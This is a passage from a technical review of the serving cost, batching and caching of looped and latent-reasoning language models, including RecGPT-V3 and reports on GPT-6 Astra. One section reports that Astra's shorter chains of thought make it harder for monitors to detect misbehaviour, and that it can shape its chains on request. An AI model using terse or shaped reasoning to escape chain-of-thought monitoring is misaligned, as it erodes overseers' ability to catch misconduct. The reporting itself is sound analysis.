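$$s_i = \frac{\lVert h_i^{(r-1)} - h_i^{(r-2)} \rVert}{\lVert h_i^{(r-1)} \rVert},$$

where $h_i^{(r)}$ is the vector of token $i$ after loop $r$. Only the top 25% of tokens run the third loop, and 10% run the fourth. The others keep their earlier vectors, keys and values.

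During decoding, each loop after the first reuses the previous loop's attention result for the new token and recomputes only the contributions of the 10% of earlier tokens that received the most attention. The cache stores the first loop's keys and values in 4 bits per number. For later loops, it stores only the differences from the previous loop, also in 4 bits per number. These differences are small, so rounding them causes less error than rounding the full values.

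A prompt token therefore fills $1 + 1 + 0.25 + 0.10 = 2.35$ slots on average instead of four, and each slot is a quarter of the usual size. This would make the cache 6.8 times smaller. Yang and Liu measured a reduction of only 5.85 times, partly because the 4-bit format needs scaling factors and the most recent 64 tokens stay in 16 bits.

Across four Ouro models and Huginn, FlashLoop made benchmark runs 1.52 to 1.64 times as fast and reduced peak cache memory by a factor of 5.2 to 6.1. Average accuracy changed by between −0.9 and +0.4 percentage points. Yang and Liu conclude that looped models now take about the same resources to run as unlooped models of equal quality, or fewer. Their figures only partly support this. Ouro-2.6B's 48 GiB of cache would shrink to about 8 GiB, still twice what Llama 3.1 8B needs without compression. Most of the reduction comes from 4-bit storage, which Llama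 could also use.

Yang and Liu timed whole benchmark runs, so their speedup includes any change in answer length, which a time per token would miss. But three of the five benchmarks are multiple choice, where the model usually writes nothing, so prefill may account for much of the time. On MATH-500, the accuracy of the version of Ouro-2.6B that writes long chains fell from 59.0% to 55.6%. If the overall speedup of 1.64x also holds on MATH-500, the speedup per solved problem is about 1.55x.

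For a long written chain, FlashLoop's decode savings matter most, and they depend on context length. They come from faster cache reads, which take up more time as the chain grows. Each new token still goes through all four loops, so the server reads the weights four times, as it did without FlashLoop.

### Eight loops with arithmetic to spare

In *InfuseLoop*, Sun, Hu and colleagues (2026) extended the parallel design to eight loops. They cite *LoopCoder-v2*'s finding that quality declines beyond two parallel loops, and in their own tests the original design predicted text less accurately with eight loops than with four.

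In that design, each loop receives only the previous result for the same prediction. In InfuseLoop, it also receives what the shallower loops computed for later predictions. In the table of three loops above, loop 3 would predict token 5 using loop 2's result for token 5 and loop 1's result for token 6, both from the pass before. These results contain no information about future tokens, since every loop has processed only the text so far.

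The researchers trained models with 0.6 billion parameters on 6 billion tokens. Average accuracy over seven benchmarks was 41.1% without loops, 42.2% with eight loops in the original parallel design, 43.1% with InfuseLoop and 43.7% with eight plain loops. InfuseLoop took 23.3% longer to decode than the unlooped model, and plain looping took about 7.7 times as long as InfuseLoop. The cache grew by 21.9% with 2,048 tokens of context but by only 5.5% with 8,192, because the local windows have a fixed size.

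InfuseLoop raised the number of correct answers by about 5% and the time per token by 23%. Unless it also shortens the answers, each correct answer takes more time than before.

Eight loops add little time because decoding leaves most of the arithmetic units idle on the GB200, a newer NVIDIA accelerator. Sun and colleagues estimate that InfuseLoop performs 26.8 operations per byte with 32 requests and 4,096 tokens of context. The GB200 becomes compute-bound only at 312.5 operations per byte. All eight loops share each read of the weights and the main cache, so the extra arithmetic runs on units that would otherwise be idle while waiting for data from memory.

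This would be harder with a larger model than the small model's test suggests. In that test, the cache accounts for about 93% of the bytes, and cache reads involve little arithmetic. With the same batch, context and number of loops, the 8-billion-parameter example would perform about 140 operations per byte, nearly half of what the GB200 can perform per byte.

A larger batch can use up the remaining spare arithmetic capacity. For the 8-billion-parameter model on an H100 with 256 requests, each with 300 tokens of context, reading the weights and cache takes 7.8 milliseconds per step, and the arithmetic for one loop takes 4.1. Eight parallel loops would need 33 milliseconds of arithmetic, so the step would take more than four times as long. Sun and colleagues measured the start of this effect, with the throughput gap between the looped and unlooped models widening as the batch grows.

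Parallel loops slow a model less when contexts are longer. Once the average context in the H100 example passes about 3,300 tokens, reading each request's cache takes longer than the weight arithmetic for eight loops, however many requests the server handles. In Sun and colleagues' test, InfuseLoop kept 86.5% of the unlooped model's throughput with 32 requests at 8,192 tokens. Parallel loops therefore reduce throughput least in a model that still writes long chains. But Sun and colleagues point out that speculative decoding uses the same spare arithmetic capacity, so a provider may not get the full benefit of both.

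A provider with spare arithmetic capacity could also run a larger unlooped model. Sun and colleagues cite a controlled comparison of two models that used the same amount of arithmetic per token. An unlooped model with 3.9 billion parameters matched or beat a three-loop model with 1.4 billion on all 12 benchmarks. The larger model takes up more memory but needs no special software.

### Whether looping shortens the written chain

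None of these timing tests measures how much shorter a looped model's written chain becomes. ByteDance's researchers fixed the output at 256 tokens, and Sun and colleagues fixed it at 2,048, so every version in each test wrote the same amount. Yang and Liu timed whole answers, but they compared each looped model with a faster version of itself. Ouro's developers compared models that write chains and report that Ouro-2.6B solved 64.7% of AIME 2024 while the unlooped Qwen3-8B solved 73.0%, but those scores don't show which model used fewer tokens.

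The closest evidence is the August 2026 experiment that Raschka cites, but the model in it didn't loop its layers, and its chains were shorter only before instruction training.

Under the break-even conditions derived earlier, Ouro-2.6B could generate at most 77% as many tokens as Llama 3.1 8B and still match its speed for a single user with a short context. On a busy server with long chains, where cache reads take up most of the time, the limit would be about 29%.

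## Batching, caching and interruption when reasoning is latent

Early exit could also lower a looped model's cost per token, but on a shared server a skipped loop doesn't automatically save time.

### Why tokens with different loop counts don't fit in one batch

Continuous batching treats the pass that produces each token as a single unit. Suppose one token in a batch of 64 needs two loops through the shared block and the other 63 need four. After the second loop, the first token is ready for the final layers, but the others have to go through the block again. An ordinary engine can't do both in one pass, so it runs all four loops for every token.

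The engine could instead drop tokens as they finish and continue with a smaller batch. This saves arithmetic but, in a small batch, little time. Schwethelm and colleagues model the time for one loop as

$$t = \delta + \gamma N_b + \alpha N_c,$$

where $N_b$ is the number of tokens in the batch and $N_c$ the number of cache entries they read. The fixed time $\delta$ is the 5.4 milliseconds given earlier for Ouro-1.4B on an H100. With 128 tokens of context, the other two terms add up to as much only at about 140 requests. By this fit, a loop takes 7.9 milliseconds for 64 requests and 6.6 for 32, so losing half the batch saves 16% of the time.

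The saving is larger with long contexts, because when a token leaves the loop, its cache reads stop too. At 8,192 tokens of context, the time that grows with batch size exceeds the fixed time before the batch reaches ten requests, and halving a batch of 32 would save about 40% of the total time.

### Continuous depth batching, step by step

With continuous depth batching, the scheduler forms a new batch after every loop instead of after every token. It keeps four queues: prompts waiting for prefill, new tokens waiting for the initial layers, tokens waiting for their next loop, and tokens that have left the loop and need the final layers.

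When a token leaves the loop, the server runs the final layers to get that request's next token, passes the new token through the initial layers, and puts it in the loop queue. It does this before anything else so that freed places fill quickly. If no token is waiting to finish, the server admits new prompts when enough places are free, and otherwise it runs another loop.

Tokens at different loops can share a pass because every loop uses the same weights. The table shows the first five passes of an Ouro run with 64 requests. Without refilling, the server waits for all 64 tokens to finish before it starts the next ones.

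| Pass through the shared block | Batch with refilling | Tokens that then leave | Batch without refilling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 in loop 1 | 0 | 64 |
| 2 | 64 in loop 2 | 1 | 64 |
| 3 | 1 in loop 1, 63 in loop 3 | 29 | 63 |
| 4 | 29 in loop 1, 1 in loop 2, 34 in loop 4 | 35 | 34 |
| 5 | 35 in loop 1, 29 in loop 2 | 9 | 64, all in loop 1 |

The server's CPU prepares the batches. If it received the list of exiting tokens only when a loop ended, the accelerator would sit idle while the CPU read the list and assembled the next batch. Schwethelm and colleagues therefore trained an exit gate to work one loop ahead. Its output in loop $r$ determines whether the token takes part in loop $r+2$, so the CPU has all of loop $r+1$ to prepare.

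The new gate cut idle time to nearly zero and left Ouro's accuracy on GSM8K about the same, but it requires every token to run at least two loops. A gate that predicted the exit before the first loop performed poorly.

### How much time early exit can save

Counting only arithmetic, the largest possible speedup of decode is

$$S_{\text{decode}} = \frac{F_0 + R_{\max}F_r}{F_0 + \bar{d}\,F_r}.$$

Here $F_0$ is the number of operations per token in the parts of the model that run once, $F_r$ the number in one loop, $R_{\max}$ the maximum loop count, and $\bar{d}$ the average number of loops run per token.

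Huginn has four layers outside the loop and four inside, and Schwethelm and colleagues ran it with at most 16 loops. If its tokens stopped after eight loops on average and every layer took equal work, the bound would be

$$\frac{4 + 16 \times 4}{4 + 8 \times 4} = \frac{68}{36} = 1.89.$$

Without the outside layers it would be 2.

Prefill lowers the bound on speedup further because it always runs every loop. It took between 3.7% and 36% of the accelerator's time in their tests. By the formula used earlier to bound LLoCoT's speedup, a decode speedup of 1.89 gives an overall speedup of 1.83 at the lower share and 1.43 at the higher one.

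### Results on one H100

Schwethelm and colleagues used three workloads: short instructions, ShareGPT conversations, and long scientific articles to summarize. They fixed the length of every answer and replayed recorded exit decisions, so each scheduler had the same work to do. The baseline was continuous batching that ran every token through the maximum number of loops.

| | Ouro-1.4B | Huginn |
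|---|---|---|
| Maximum loops | 4 | 16 |
| Layers outside the loop | 0 of 24 | 4 of 8 |
| Faster mode | With refilling | Without refilling |
| Throughput relative to the baseline | 1.32–1.53 | 1.30–1.37 |
| Share of the estimated maximum speedup | 96–99% | 83–96% |

Immediate refilling is nearly the best choice for Ouro because the model does almost no computation outside its loop. In Huginn, the initial and final layers together take about as long as 1.2 loops, and running them for a handful of tokens takes nearly as long as running them for many. Waiting for finished tokens to accumulate makes those layers more efficient but leaves places in the loop empty. When the researchers removed the outside layers from Huginn, immediate refilling became nearly the best choice there too. But such layers can improve accuracy, so a designer may have reason to keep them.

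The gains held when requests arrived at random times over ten minutes. The server could accept more requests per second before a queue built up and response times rose sharply. For Ouro, refilling added about twice as much capacity as only dropping finished tokens, while for Huginn the two modes did equally well. The advantage disappeared when the researchers set the exit gates so that few tokens left early.

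Ouro's throughput result depends on all loops sharing a single cache slot. In the researchers' own accuracy test, this layout cut the released model's GSM8K score from 78.1% to 0.2%. Keeping a slot for each loop would require four times the memory, plus copying whenever a token exits early, so the released model might gain less.

Better software might also make refilling less valuable. Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *What Sets the Serving Speed of Looped Language Models?* that generating one Ouro token for a single user takes 5,689 separate GPU operations, most of them very small. Merging many of these made generation 1.11 to 1.59 times as fast without changing any of 1,014 outputs. If small operations account for much of Ouro's fixed 5.4 milliseconds, merging them would let smaller batches finish sooner, so the server would lose less by leaving places empty.

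Answers in the workloads averaged between 60 and 370 tokens, so none included long written chains. Judging from the latency model, early exit should work at least as well for a long chain, because prefill takes a smaller share of the time and each skipped loop also skips a long cache read. Nobody appears to have tested this.

Schwethelm and colleagues also left out several features of commercial servers: multiple accelerators, interrupting requests when memory runs out, prefix caching and speculative decoding. Lu and colleagues used an engine with many of these features but ran a fixed number of loops, so how the features interact with early exit is still unknown.

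### Continuous thoughts and text in one batch

Continuous thoughts are easier to batch than early exit because a latent step differs from a written one only in where the next input comes from. A server can therefore process both kinds of step in one pass if it tracks which requests are in their latent phase.

Yuan, Liang and colleagues (2026) added latent reasoning to vLLM in *Judging in Latent Space*, for a model that judges which of two responses is better. At each latent step, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The server then takes a weighted average of the input vectors of the ten most probable tokens and uses it as the next input. When the most probable token is the one that ends the reasoning, the model switches to text for that request and gives its verdict. Each request keeps its own latent state, so requests with 40 latent steps and requests with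 100 can run together under continuous batching.

To compare the time per step, Yuan and colleagues forced the latent judge and a version that writes its evaluation to generate exactly 50 positions for each of 1,628 comparisons. The written version took 46.5 seconds and the latent one 45.7. The latent judge's steps were all latent, so this test doesn't measure a batch that mixes latent and text steps. The ordinary runs did mix them, but with only a few tokens of text per request. Mixing long stretches of text with long latent phases should take no more time per step, but this remains unmeasured.

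With natural lengths, the latent judge needed about a ninth as many steps. The table shows how long 716 comparisons took on eight GPUs, with five votes per comparison.

| Software | Written evaluation | Continuous thoughts | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face Transformers | 8,196 s | 1,002 s | 8.2 |
| vLLM | 540 s | 88 s | 6.1 |

Running the evaluations with written reasoning on vLLM took about half as long as running them with latent reasoning on the general-purpose library. A latent method that couldn't run on a serving engine would therefore lose more time than it saved. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports an even larger gap for ordinary text, with a 27.1-fold gain from using fixed batches instead of handling one request at a time, and another 20.5-fold gain from moving to vLLM. The 20.5-fold figure compares complete software stacks, so it doesn't show how much continuous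 batching contributed by itself.

The speedup from latent reasoning is smaller on vLLM, probably because prefill takes up more of the remaining time, and both judges need it for prompts of about 900 tokens. The latent judge was about as accurate as the written one, averaging 73.5% on the four timed benchmarks compared with 72.1%. But a third version, trained to give its verdict without any reasoning, averaged 71.8%, so these tasks needed little reasoning of either kind.

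Some models switch repeatedly between text and vectors. *A\*-Thought-V2* (2026) replaces redundant steps in a written solution with latent tokens and leaves the other steps as text. HybridAgent alternates in a similar way. Yuan and colleagues' server switches each request only once, but it should not need a new kind of pass to switch back.

Methods that refine a block of vectors together, such as PCCoT and FLaRe, fit less easily into existing serving engines. Each pass processes 8 or 24 positions per request instead of one, much like a short chunk of prefill. Some engines already mix prefill and decode in one batch, so a server could probably schedule these passes too. It would also have to overwrite the block's cache entries after each round, which ordinary decoding never does.

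### Reusing the cache in long agent sessions

An agent that writes code sends its whole history back to the model after each tool call. According to vLLM's developers, the coding sessions in AgentX, a benchmark from the research firm SemiAnalysis, have a median of 43 turns, with a median input of 142,000 tokens and a median output of 444. The server can find over 96% of the input in its prefix cache, which leaves under 6,000 tokens to process for the median input.

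At 128 KiB per token, the 8-billion-parameter model from the earlier example needs 18.6 GB of cache for an input of that length. Looping all its layers four times, with separate entries for each loop, would raise this to 74 GB, more than the 64 GB left on the card after the weights. Models designed for long contexts store much less per token, but looping would multiply their caches too.

Lu and colleagues tested Ouro-1.4B on a GH200, an NVIDIA accelerator with more memory than the H100. With 32 agent sessions, the model reused 79.5% of its prompt tokens from the cache. With 64, this fell to 24.8%, because the sessions no longer fit in a cache of about 98,000 tokens. The same memory would hold nearly 400,000 tokens if all four loops could share their entries. A cache miss also takes more computation in a looped model, because the server has to run every loop of the prefill again.

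The engine never reused a cached prefix for Huginn, because it made a cached page available only after every layer had written an entry for every loop, and Huginn's layers outside the loop run only once. Lu and colleagues changed this rule, but the model then gave different answers depending on whether its prompt came from the cache. Huginn starts each token's loops from random noise, and the engine drew that noise in the order it processed tokens, so skipping the cached tokens shifted the noise for all later ones.

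Computing the noise from the request's seed and the token's position fixed this. On a GPU, 108 of 128 cached runs then matched the uncached runs exactly. The other 20 differed because processing fewer tokens at once changes how the hardware rounds numbers. Across all 1,319 GSM8K test questions, the new noise changed accuracy by 0.53 percentage points, about one standard error.

A few continuous thoughts per turn would add little to the cache. Six in each of 43 turns make 258 entries, compared with 142,000 for the rest of the input. But they would complicate the lookup, because stored text in a prefix cache is usually looked up by its token IDs, and Coconut's thoughts have none. The server would need another label, such as a session number or a hash of the vectors. It could instead discard the thoughts after each turn, as it can with a written chain, but it would then have to rebuild the cache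 for the answer that followed them.

vLLM already handles something similar in models that replace some attention layers with a running state, which summarizes all earlier tokens. Reusing a prefix in such a model requires a copy of the state at exactly the point where the prefix ends. The engine saves one at the end of each turn's prompt, and another when it meets the same shared prefix a second time. A latent reasoning system could use the same approach for vectors it can't recover from text.

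Each written token that latent reasoning removes could save far more accelerator time in an agent session than in a short conversation. With 142,000 tokens of context, the 8-billion-parameter model takes 5.6 milliseconds per token to read the session's cache, and batching can't reduce that time. In the earlier batch of 64, a token took 0.23 milliseconds of accelerator time in total. However, the agent's outputs are short, with a median of 444 tokens, and that count includes tool calls and answers that the model still has to write.

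### Restoring a request after eviction

When memory fills up, a server may interrupt a request and free its cache. It can copy the cache to ordinary memory and restore it later, or delete it and recompute it. Recomputing the cache for text requires only the token IDs, and because the server already has them all, it can process them in one parallel prefill. The example model takes 39 seconds to write an 8,000-token chain, but about 0.15 seconds to reprocess it at peak speed.

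Coconut's continuous thoughts can lose this advantage, because each one is the input to the next. If the server hasn't saved the vectors, it has to recompute them one at a time. If it has saved them, it already has every input and can rebuild the cache in parallel, as with text.

Each vector in the example model has 4,096 numbers of two bytes each. The table compares the storage each option needs, assuming four bytes for a token number and four for a weight.

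| What the server keeps | Size per position | Six positions | 8,000 positions | How it restores the cache |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token numbers (text only) | 4 bytes | 24 bytes | 32 KB | One parallel prefill |
| Ten token numbers and weights per thought | 80 bytes | 480 bytes | 640 KB | One parallel prefill |
| Full input vectors | 8 KiB | 49 KB | 66 MB | One parallel prefill |
| The whole KV cache | 128 KiB | 786 KB | 1.05 GB | Copying it back |
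| Only the prompt | 0 | 0 | 0 | Repeating the thoughts in order |

A full vector takes 2,048 times as much space as a token number but only a sixteenth as much as the cache entry it produces. Saving the vectors matters little for a chain of six latent steps, because repeating them takes 29 milliseconds. Repeating 300 steps would take about 1.4 seconds on an idle card, and repeating 8,000 would take as long as it did the first time. A provider with long latent chains would therefore want to save the vectors.

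The second row describes Yuan and colleagues' format. They saved their judge's thoughts as token numbers and weights, and in another experiment they inserted thoughts from one run into a fresh context without the original cache. The judge's preferences shifted in the direction of the inserted thoughts, so the thoughts still carried information after the transfer. Nobody seems to have timed this way of recovering from an eviction, and the times above come from the cost model.

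Recomputing the thoughts may also change them slightly, because rounding can differ with the number of tokens the server processes together, as it did with Huginn.

None of this applies to methods that append a fixed number of blank tokens to the prompt, such as the search model in *Retrieval Grounding Latent Reasoning for Dense Retrieval* (2026), because a server could restore those tokens together with the prompt.

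A looped model that writes text can rebuild its cache from token IDs, but each token has to go through every loop again. Early exit makes the rebuilt cache less exact. Schwethelm and colleagues point out that their prefill always runs at full depth, so tokens that originally exited early may get different keys and values. Copying the cache to ordinary memory avoids this, but a plain looped model has $R$ times as much to copy.

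The same copying problem arises when a provider runs prefill on one GPU and decode on another. In Lu and colleagues' test with 32 requests, the original engine took a median of 2.85 seconds after prefill to finish sending a request's cache, about as long as the prefill itself. Allowing more data in transit at once helped cut this to 16 milliseconds, so most of the delay came from the software.

### What serving engines support

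vLLM can run Ouro, but only with a fixed number of loops. The model page for ByteDance's *Ouro 1.4B* warns that vLLM doesn't support early exit and always runs every loop. The page for the larger *Ouro 2.6B* carried the same warning in August 2026. A provider that uses the standard engine therefore gets none of the savings from continuous depth batching.

Specialized engines do more. Schwethelm and colleagues built theirs on components from Hugging Face Transformers, vLLM and SGLang. vllm-rlt, the open-source engine that Lu and colleagues tested, supports early exit, prefix caching, speculative decoding and separate prefill servers for looped models. When Lu and colleagues began, its default setup couldn't load a real Huginn checkpoint on separate prefill and decode servers, and almost half of the cache space it reserved for each Huginn token stayed empty. Their changes raised the engine's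 throughput by a factor of 1.65 to 2.15 for Ouro and 1.77 to 3.16 for Huginn.

With Yuan and colleagues' extension, vLLM's scheduler, cache and multi-GPU support can all work with continuous thoughts as vector inputs. The extension handles weighted mixtures of token vectors, but Coconut's raw output vectors would need a different input path. It is unclear whether SGLang's standard release can run either kind.

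## Evidence from products: a recommendation system and GPT-6 Astra

A company that runs its own servers and needs only one kind of answer can avoid many of these software problems. Taobao, a Chinese shopping platform with hundreds of millions of daily users, is one example. Its RecGPT-V3 system uses latent reasoning to choose products for the "Guess What You Like" feed on its home page. The *RecGPT-V3 Technical Report*, from July 2026, covers the system's accuracy and running time.

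### Ten latent tokens in place of a written chain

In RecGPT-V3, a planner model uses a user's past clicks and purchases to describe the user's main interests. Expert models, built on the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3-14B, each take one of these descriptions and predict what the user will want next. They output short product phrases and codes for groups of similar products, and a retrieval model finds matching items.

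The RecGPT team first had a larger model, DeepSeek-V3.2, write chains of thought for the experts' task, and trained the experts to imitate them. It then divided each chain into segments of up to 20 steps, where a step is one line of text, and assigned a latent token to each segment. For a chain of $N$ steps, the number of latent tokens is

$$K = \min\left(\left\lceil \frac{N}{20} \right\rceil, 10\right).$$

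A chain of 150 steps gets eight tokens. A chain of 300 steps gets ten, which cover only its first 200 steps.

The latent tokens are new entries in the model's vocabulary and have no meaning at first. To give them meaning, the team replaced one segment, several segments or all of each chain with latent tokens and trained the model to reconstruct the missing text. In use, the model processes the latent tokens during prefill and decodes only its answer. Because the tokens themselves are the same for every user, a server should be able to batch, cache and restore these requests like ordinary text.

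### How much time the latent tokens save

The team timed both kinds of reasoning on 1,000 samples with the same hardware. With a written chain, the model generated 2,840 tokens per sample and the run took 1,020 seconds. With latent tokens, it generated 122 tokens per sample and the run took 295 seconds, or 71.1% less. Both token counts include the answer. If ten of the 122 tokens are latent, the answer takes about 112, which leaves about 2,730 for the written chain.

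Output fell by a factor of 23, but the run was only 3.5 times as fast. If every output token takes the same time, about 262 seconds of each run didn't depend on output length and were presumably spent mostly on prefill. That time was 26% of the first run and 89% of the second. Shortening the output further could save at most another 33 seconds.

The report also concludes that the bottleneck has moved from decode to prefill, but the throughput figures it cites don't fit its other numbers. At the stated 531,000 output tokens per minute, the written-chain run would have generated about 9,000 tokens per sample in 17 minutes, instead of the reported 2,840. The estimate above uses only the output lengths and total times.

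The next table compares accuracy. The hit rate measures how well the product categories in the model's top 30 predictions match what users clicked over two weeks. The click-through rate is an average over the top 100 products that the predictions retrieve.

| Version of the expert model | Hit rate | Click-through rate |
|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 30.5% | 6.24% |
| Written chain | 35.1% | 6.38% |
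| Latent tokens | 34.6% | 6.49% |
| Latent tokens and reinforcement learning | 36.9% | 6.79% |

The latent tokens kept 90% of the written chain's improvement in hit rate. The last version, trained with reinforcement learning, beats the written chain on both measures, but the team didn't give the written-chain model that training, which might have improved it just as much. The reward was also an average click score for the top 100 retrieved products, which is almost the same quantity as the table's final column.

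### What runs in production

Taobao's live system uses the version in the last row. The team tested it against the previous system, RecGPT-V2, by giving each 1% of the platform's traffic. In the main feed, the number of purchases rose by 1.97% and their total value by 3.97%. The test doesn't show how much the latent tokens contributed, because RecGPT-V3 also introduced the product codes and a new way of storing each user's history, and no group of users received recommendations from the written-chain version.

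The experts in RecGPT-V3 use 15% more computation than those in RecGPT-V2. The report attributes this to longer contexts, which now contain product codes and latent tokens. Total serving cost still fell by 52.4%, because the planner costs about 20 times as much as an expert and now needs 55.8% less computation. It reads a compact summary of the user's history instead of the full record. The three figures agree:

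$$1 - \frac{20 \times 0.442 + 1.15}{21} = 0.524.$$

The whole reduction in production computation therefore came from the planner. The 71.1% saving is relative to an expert that writes out its chain of thought. The experts in RecGPT-V2 apparently wrote no such chain, since replacing one should have reduced their computation. Latent reasoning let Taobao add reasoning with little extra computation, but it didn't reduce the computation the company was already using. If the new experts had written out their chains and used 3.46 times as much computation, in line with the timing test, the total saving would have been about 39%.

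### Why this task suits compression

The experts' answers are short, so the written chain made up about 96% of their output. LLoCoT's answers are longer, which limited its time saving to 24%. In the report's examples, the chains mostly restate the user's profile, repeat the instructions and list clicked products. The prompt already contains all of this, and the model can find it there through attention, so the latent tokens may need to carry little new information.

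The special training is easier to justify when a model handles many requests. The latent version saves 0.725 seconds per sample on the test hardware, or about 20,000 hours over 100 million predictions. A business that makes 1,000 predictions a day would save about 12 minutes a day. Taobao also has a ranking model that can score any prediction automatically, so Taobao can improve the experts without checking their reasoning. An unsuitable product in a feed also does little harm. A general assistant receives questions that need anything from a few lines of reasoning to thousands, and ten latent tokens might not be enough for the hardest.

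The RecGPT team says the model can turn its latent tokens back into a readable explanation when someone needs one. But the model also sees the prompt and the final answer as it writes the explanation, so it might write a plausible one even if the latent tokens carried little information. The report gives examples but no test with the latent tokens removed or swapped. Each explanation also requires the long decode that the method was meant to avoid.

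### Reports and statements about GPT-6 Astra

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on September 3, 2026, handles a far wider range of work than the recommendation system, but OpenAI has disclosed much less about how it runs. The claim that Astra loops its layers comes from *OpenAI Technique in 'Astra' Model Sparks Security Concerns*, which the technology news site The Information published on September 1. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) reports that the article relied on an anonymous source with knowledge of Astra's development, who said that OpenAI was using "recurrent depth", another name for looping. Hashim says the commercial benefit is better performance from a smaller, cheaper model.

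Kahn (2026) goes further in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model could make future...*, writing that looped models can match standard ones with 50% to 90% less computing power. He doesn't name the studies behind this figure, which may reflect savings in stored weights instead of computation. SMELT, a controlled comparison that Raschka describes, found a much smaller benefit. Its researchers ran the middle half of a model's layers twice and made the layers narrower to keep computation per token, total parameters and cache size about the same as in an unlooped model. They estimate that the looped design needs 6.8% to 18% less training compute to reach the same quality, but it doesn't reduce the computation needed to serve each token.

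OpenAI has neither confirmed nor denied that Astra is looped. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that the depth of Astra's computation is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". When Hashim asked for more detail, OpenAI referred him to that statement. Pachocki also said the company would share more about the architecture later. OpenAI revised Astra's system card, its main safety document for the model, on September 9, 22 and 29. The change log lists revisions to evaluations and sections on new products, but no details of the architecture.

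A September 2026 essay, *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, guesses that Astra runs three or four loops, assuming it stores somewhat fewer layers than GPT-4 had. Raschka thinks looping is highly likely but points out that Pachocki's statement would also fit a model with twice as many ordinary layers. He expects that better training methods and data account for most of Astra's improvement.

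Even knowing the model's depth wouldn't be enough to work out its compute per token. The essay compares a 32-layer model looped twice with a 64-layer model that runs once. If their layers are the same size, the two use about the same compute per token, though the looped model needs less memory for its weights. Layers can also differ in width, so a model no deeper than GPT-4 could use several times as much compute per token.

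The essay also quotes a speculative estimate of how much memory looping might save, based on a paper in which running a block twice improved a model about as much as giving it 1.38 times the parameters. At that rate, a looped model with 7.25 trillion parameters would match an unlooped one with 10 trillion and take up 28% less memory. But if all its layers ran twice, it would do 45% more arithmetic per token than the larger model.

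### Shorter chains and harder monitoring

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that a second model is less able to detect Astra's misbehavior by reading its chain of thought or watching its actions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) attributes most of the decline in what the chains reveal to the chains being shorter, less informative, and at times almost empty. At medium reasoning effort, Astra's chains were substantially shorter than Sol's. When the chains were long, the gap between the two models mostly closed, although it remained in some tests.

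OpenAI also cites tests by the UK AI Security Institute suggesting that the length of task Astra can complete without a written chain may have increased about tenfold. More loops could explain the increase, but so could a larger model or better training. Running Astra with reasoning switched off would probably be cheapest, but OpenAI says it has no plans to offer that setting.

OpenAI comes closest to ruling out looping as a cause when it discusses controllability. This is how well a model can shape its chain on request, for example by avoiding certain words. Among chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed such instructions 60.9% of the time and Sol 16.1%. OpenAI found that the increase in controllability is correlated with the increase in what Astra can do without a chain, and is "quite confident" that changes in architecture don't explain the difference in controllability. But it doesn't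 say whether they explain the shorter chains.

### What Astra costs per task

Astra costs $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. On September 4, Willison (2026), in *The Pelican comparison grid for Astra is pretty interesting*, compared this with $5 and $30 for Sol. If Astra generates $m$ tokens on a task where Sol generates $n$, Astra's output costs less when

$$50m < 30n, \quad\text{or}\quad m < 0.6n.$$

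Hidden reasoning tokens count as output tokens in this comparison. By September 9, however, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that benchmarks AI models, listed Sol at $4 and $20. CloudZero, which sells software for tracking cloud costs, calls this a promotional rate. At that price, Astra has to use less than 40% as many output tokens as Sol to cost less.

The threshold is even lower if both models process the same prompt, because Astra's input price is also higher. The last column of the table assumes that both models process 10,000 input tokens and that Sol generates 10,000 output tokens.

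| Sol's price per million tokens (input / output) | Break-even for output alone | Break-even including the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| $5 / $30 | 60% of Sol's output | 50% of Sol's output |
| $4 / $20 | 40% of Sol's output | 28% of Sol's output |

In long agent sessions, the number of turns can matter more than the length of each output. The coding sessions described earlier had a median input of 142,000 tokens per turn, about 96% of it cached, and a median output of 444. OpenAI charges a tenth of the normal input price for cached tokens and 25% more than the normal price for tokens it adds to the cache. At the higher Sol price, such a turn costs about 11.7 cents. Astra's input alone would cost 20.7 cents, so shortening its output could not make the turn cheaper than Sol's. To match Sol's cost, Astra would have to finish the work in about half as many turns.

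Published token counts show that Astra is terse, but few of them allow a direct comparison with Sol. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (Max)* reports that the model generated 54.3 million tokens at maximum reasoning effort on the Intelligence Index, a set of tests, compared with a median of 72.6 million for similar models. At $50 per million tokens, Astra's output costs $2,715. Sol would have to generate 90.5 million tokens at $30 per million, or about 136 million at $20, to cost as much.

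OODA Loop's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis benchmarks*, a summary of the same company's findings, reports that Astra used fewer tokens than Sol for similar performance on this index but cost more overall because of its higher prices. Astra's input and output prices were both 2.5 times Sol's promotional rates, so its token use, weighted by price, must have been more than 40% of Sol's. Willison also found that Astra used significantly fewer tokens than Sol at each effort level when he asked both to draw a pelican on a bicycle. In his view, this brought their costs closer together than the list prices suggest.

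The comparison with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 is more favorable to Astra. Artificial Analysis found that Astra matched Fable's score on the Intelligence Index at about 40% of the cost, and its score on a coding index at about 60%. CloudZero reports that the two models have the same basic input and output prices, so most of the cost difference probably comes from the number of tokens. On the coding index, Astra used fewer tokens than any other agent.

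### Why these figures don't isolate looping

OpenAI may set its prices according to demand, competing models or how many accelerators it has free, so the price a customer pays isn't the same as the provider's cost. Sol's output price, for example, fell by a third under the promotion, which isn't evidence that its architecture changed. A higher price per token for Astra could mean that it runs more loops, that it is a larger model or that customers are willing to pay more.

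Astra's lower token counts also have several possible explanations. OpenAI says it trained Astra to complete tasks with fewer tokens and fewer retries, and such training could also shorten an unlooped model's chains. Raschka adds that a more capable model makes fewer mistakes and backtracks less. He compares Sol with GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller model that uses about 80% more tokens for similar performance, and sees no reason to explain Astra's shorter chains differently.

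Running times are no clearer, because part of the difference between Astra and Sol may come from other software. OpenAI reports that, in a simulation of computer-use tasks, Astra took about 40 minutes per task and scored 72.6%, while Sol took about 75 minutes and scored 65.7%. OpenAI also updated the software that lets its models operate a computer, and it attributes a 1.9-fold speedup, which is about the ratio of the two running times, to the new software and Astra's efficiency combined.

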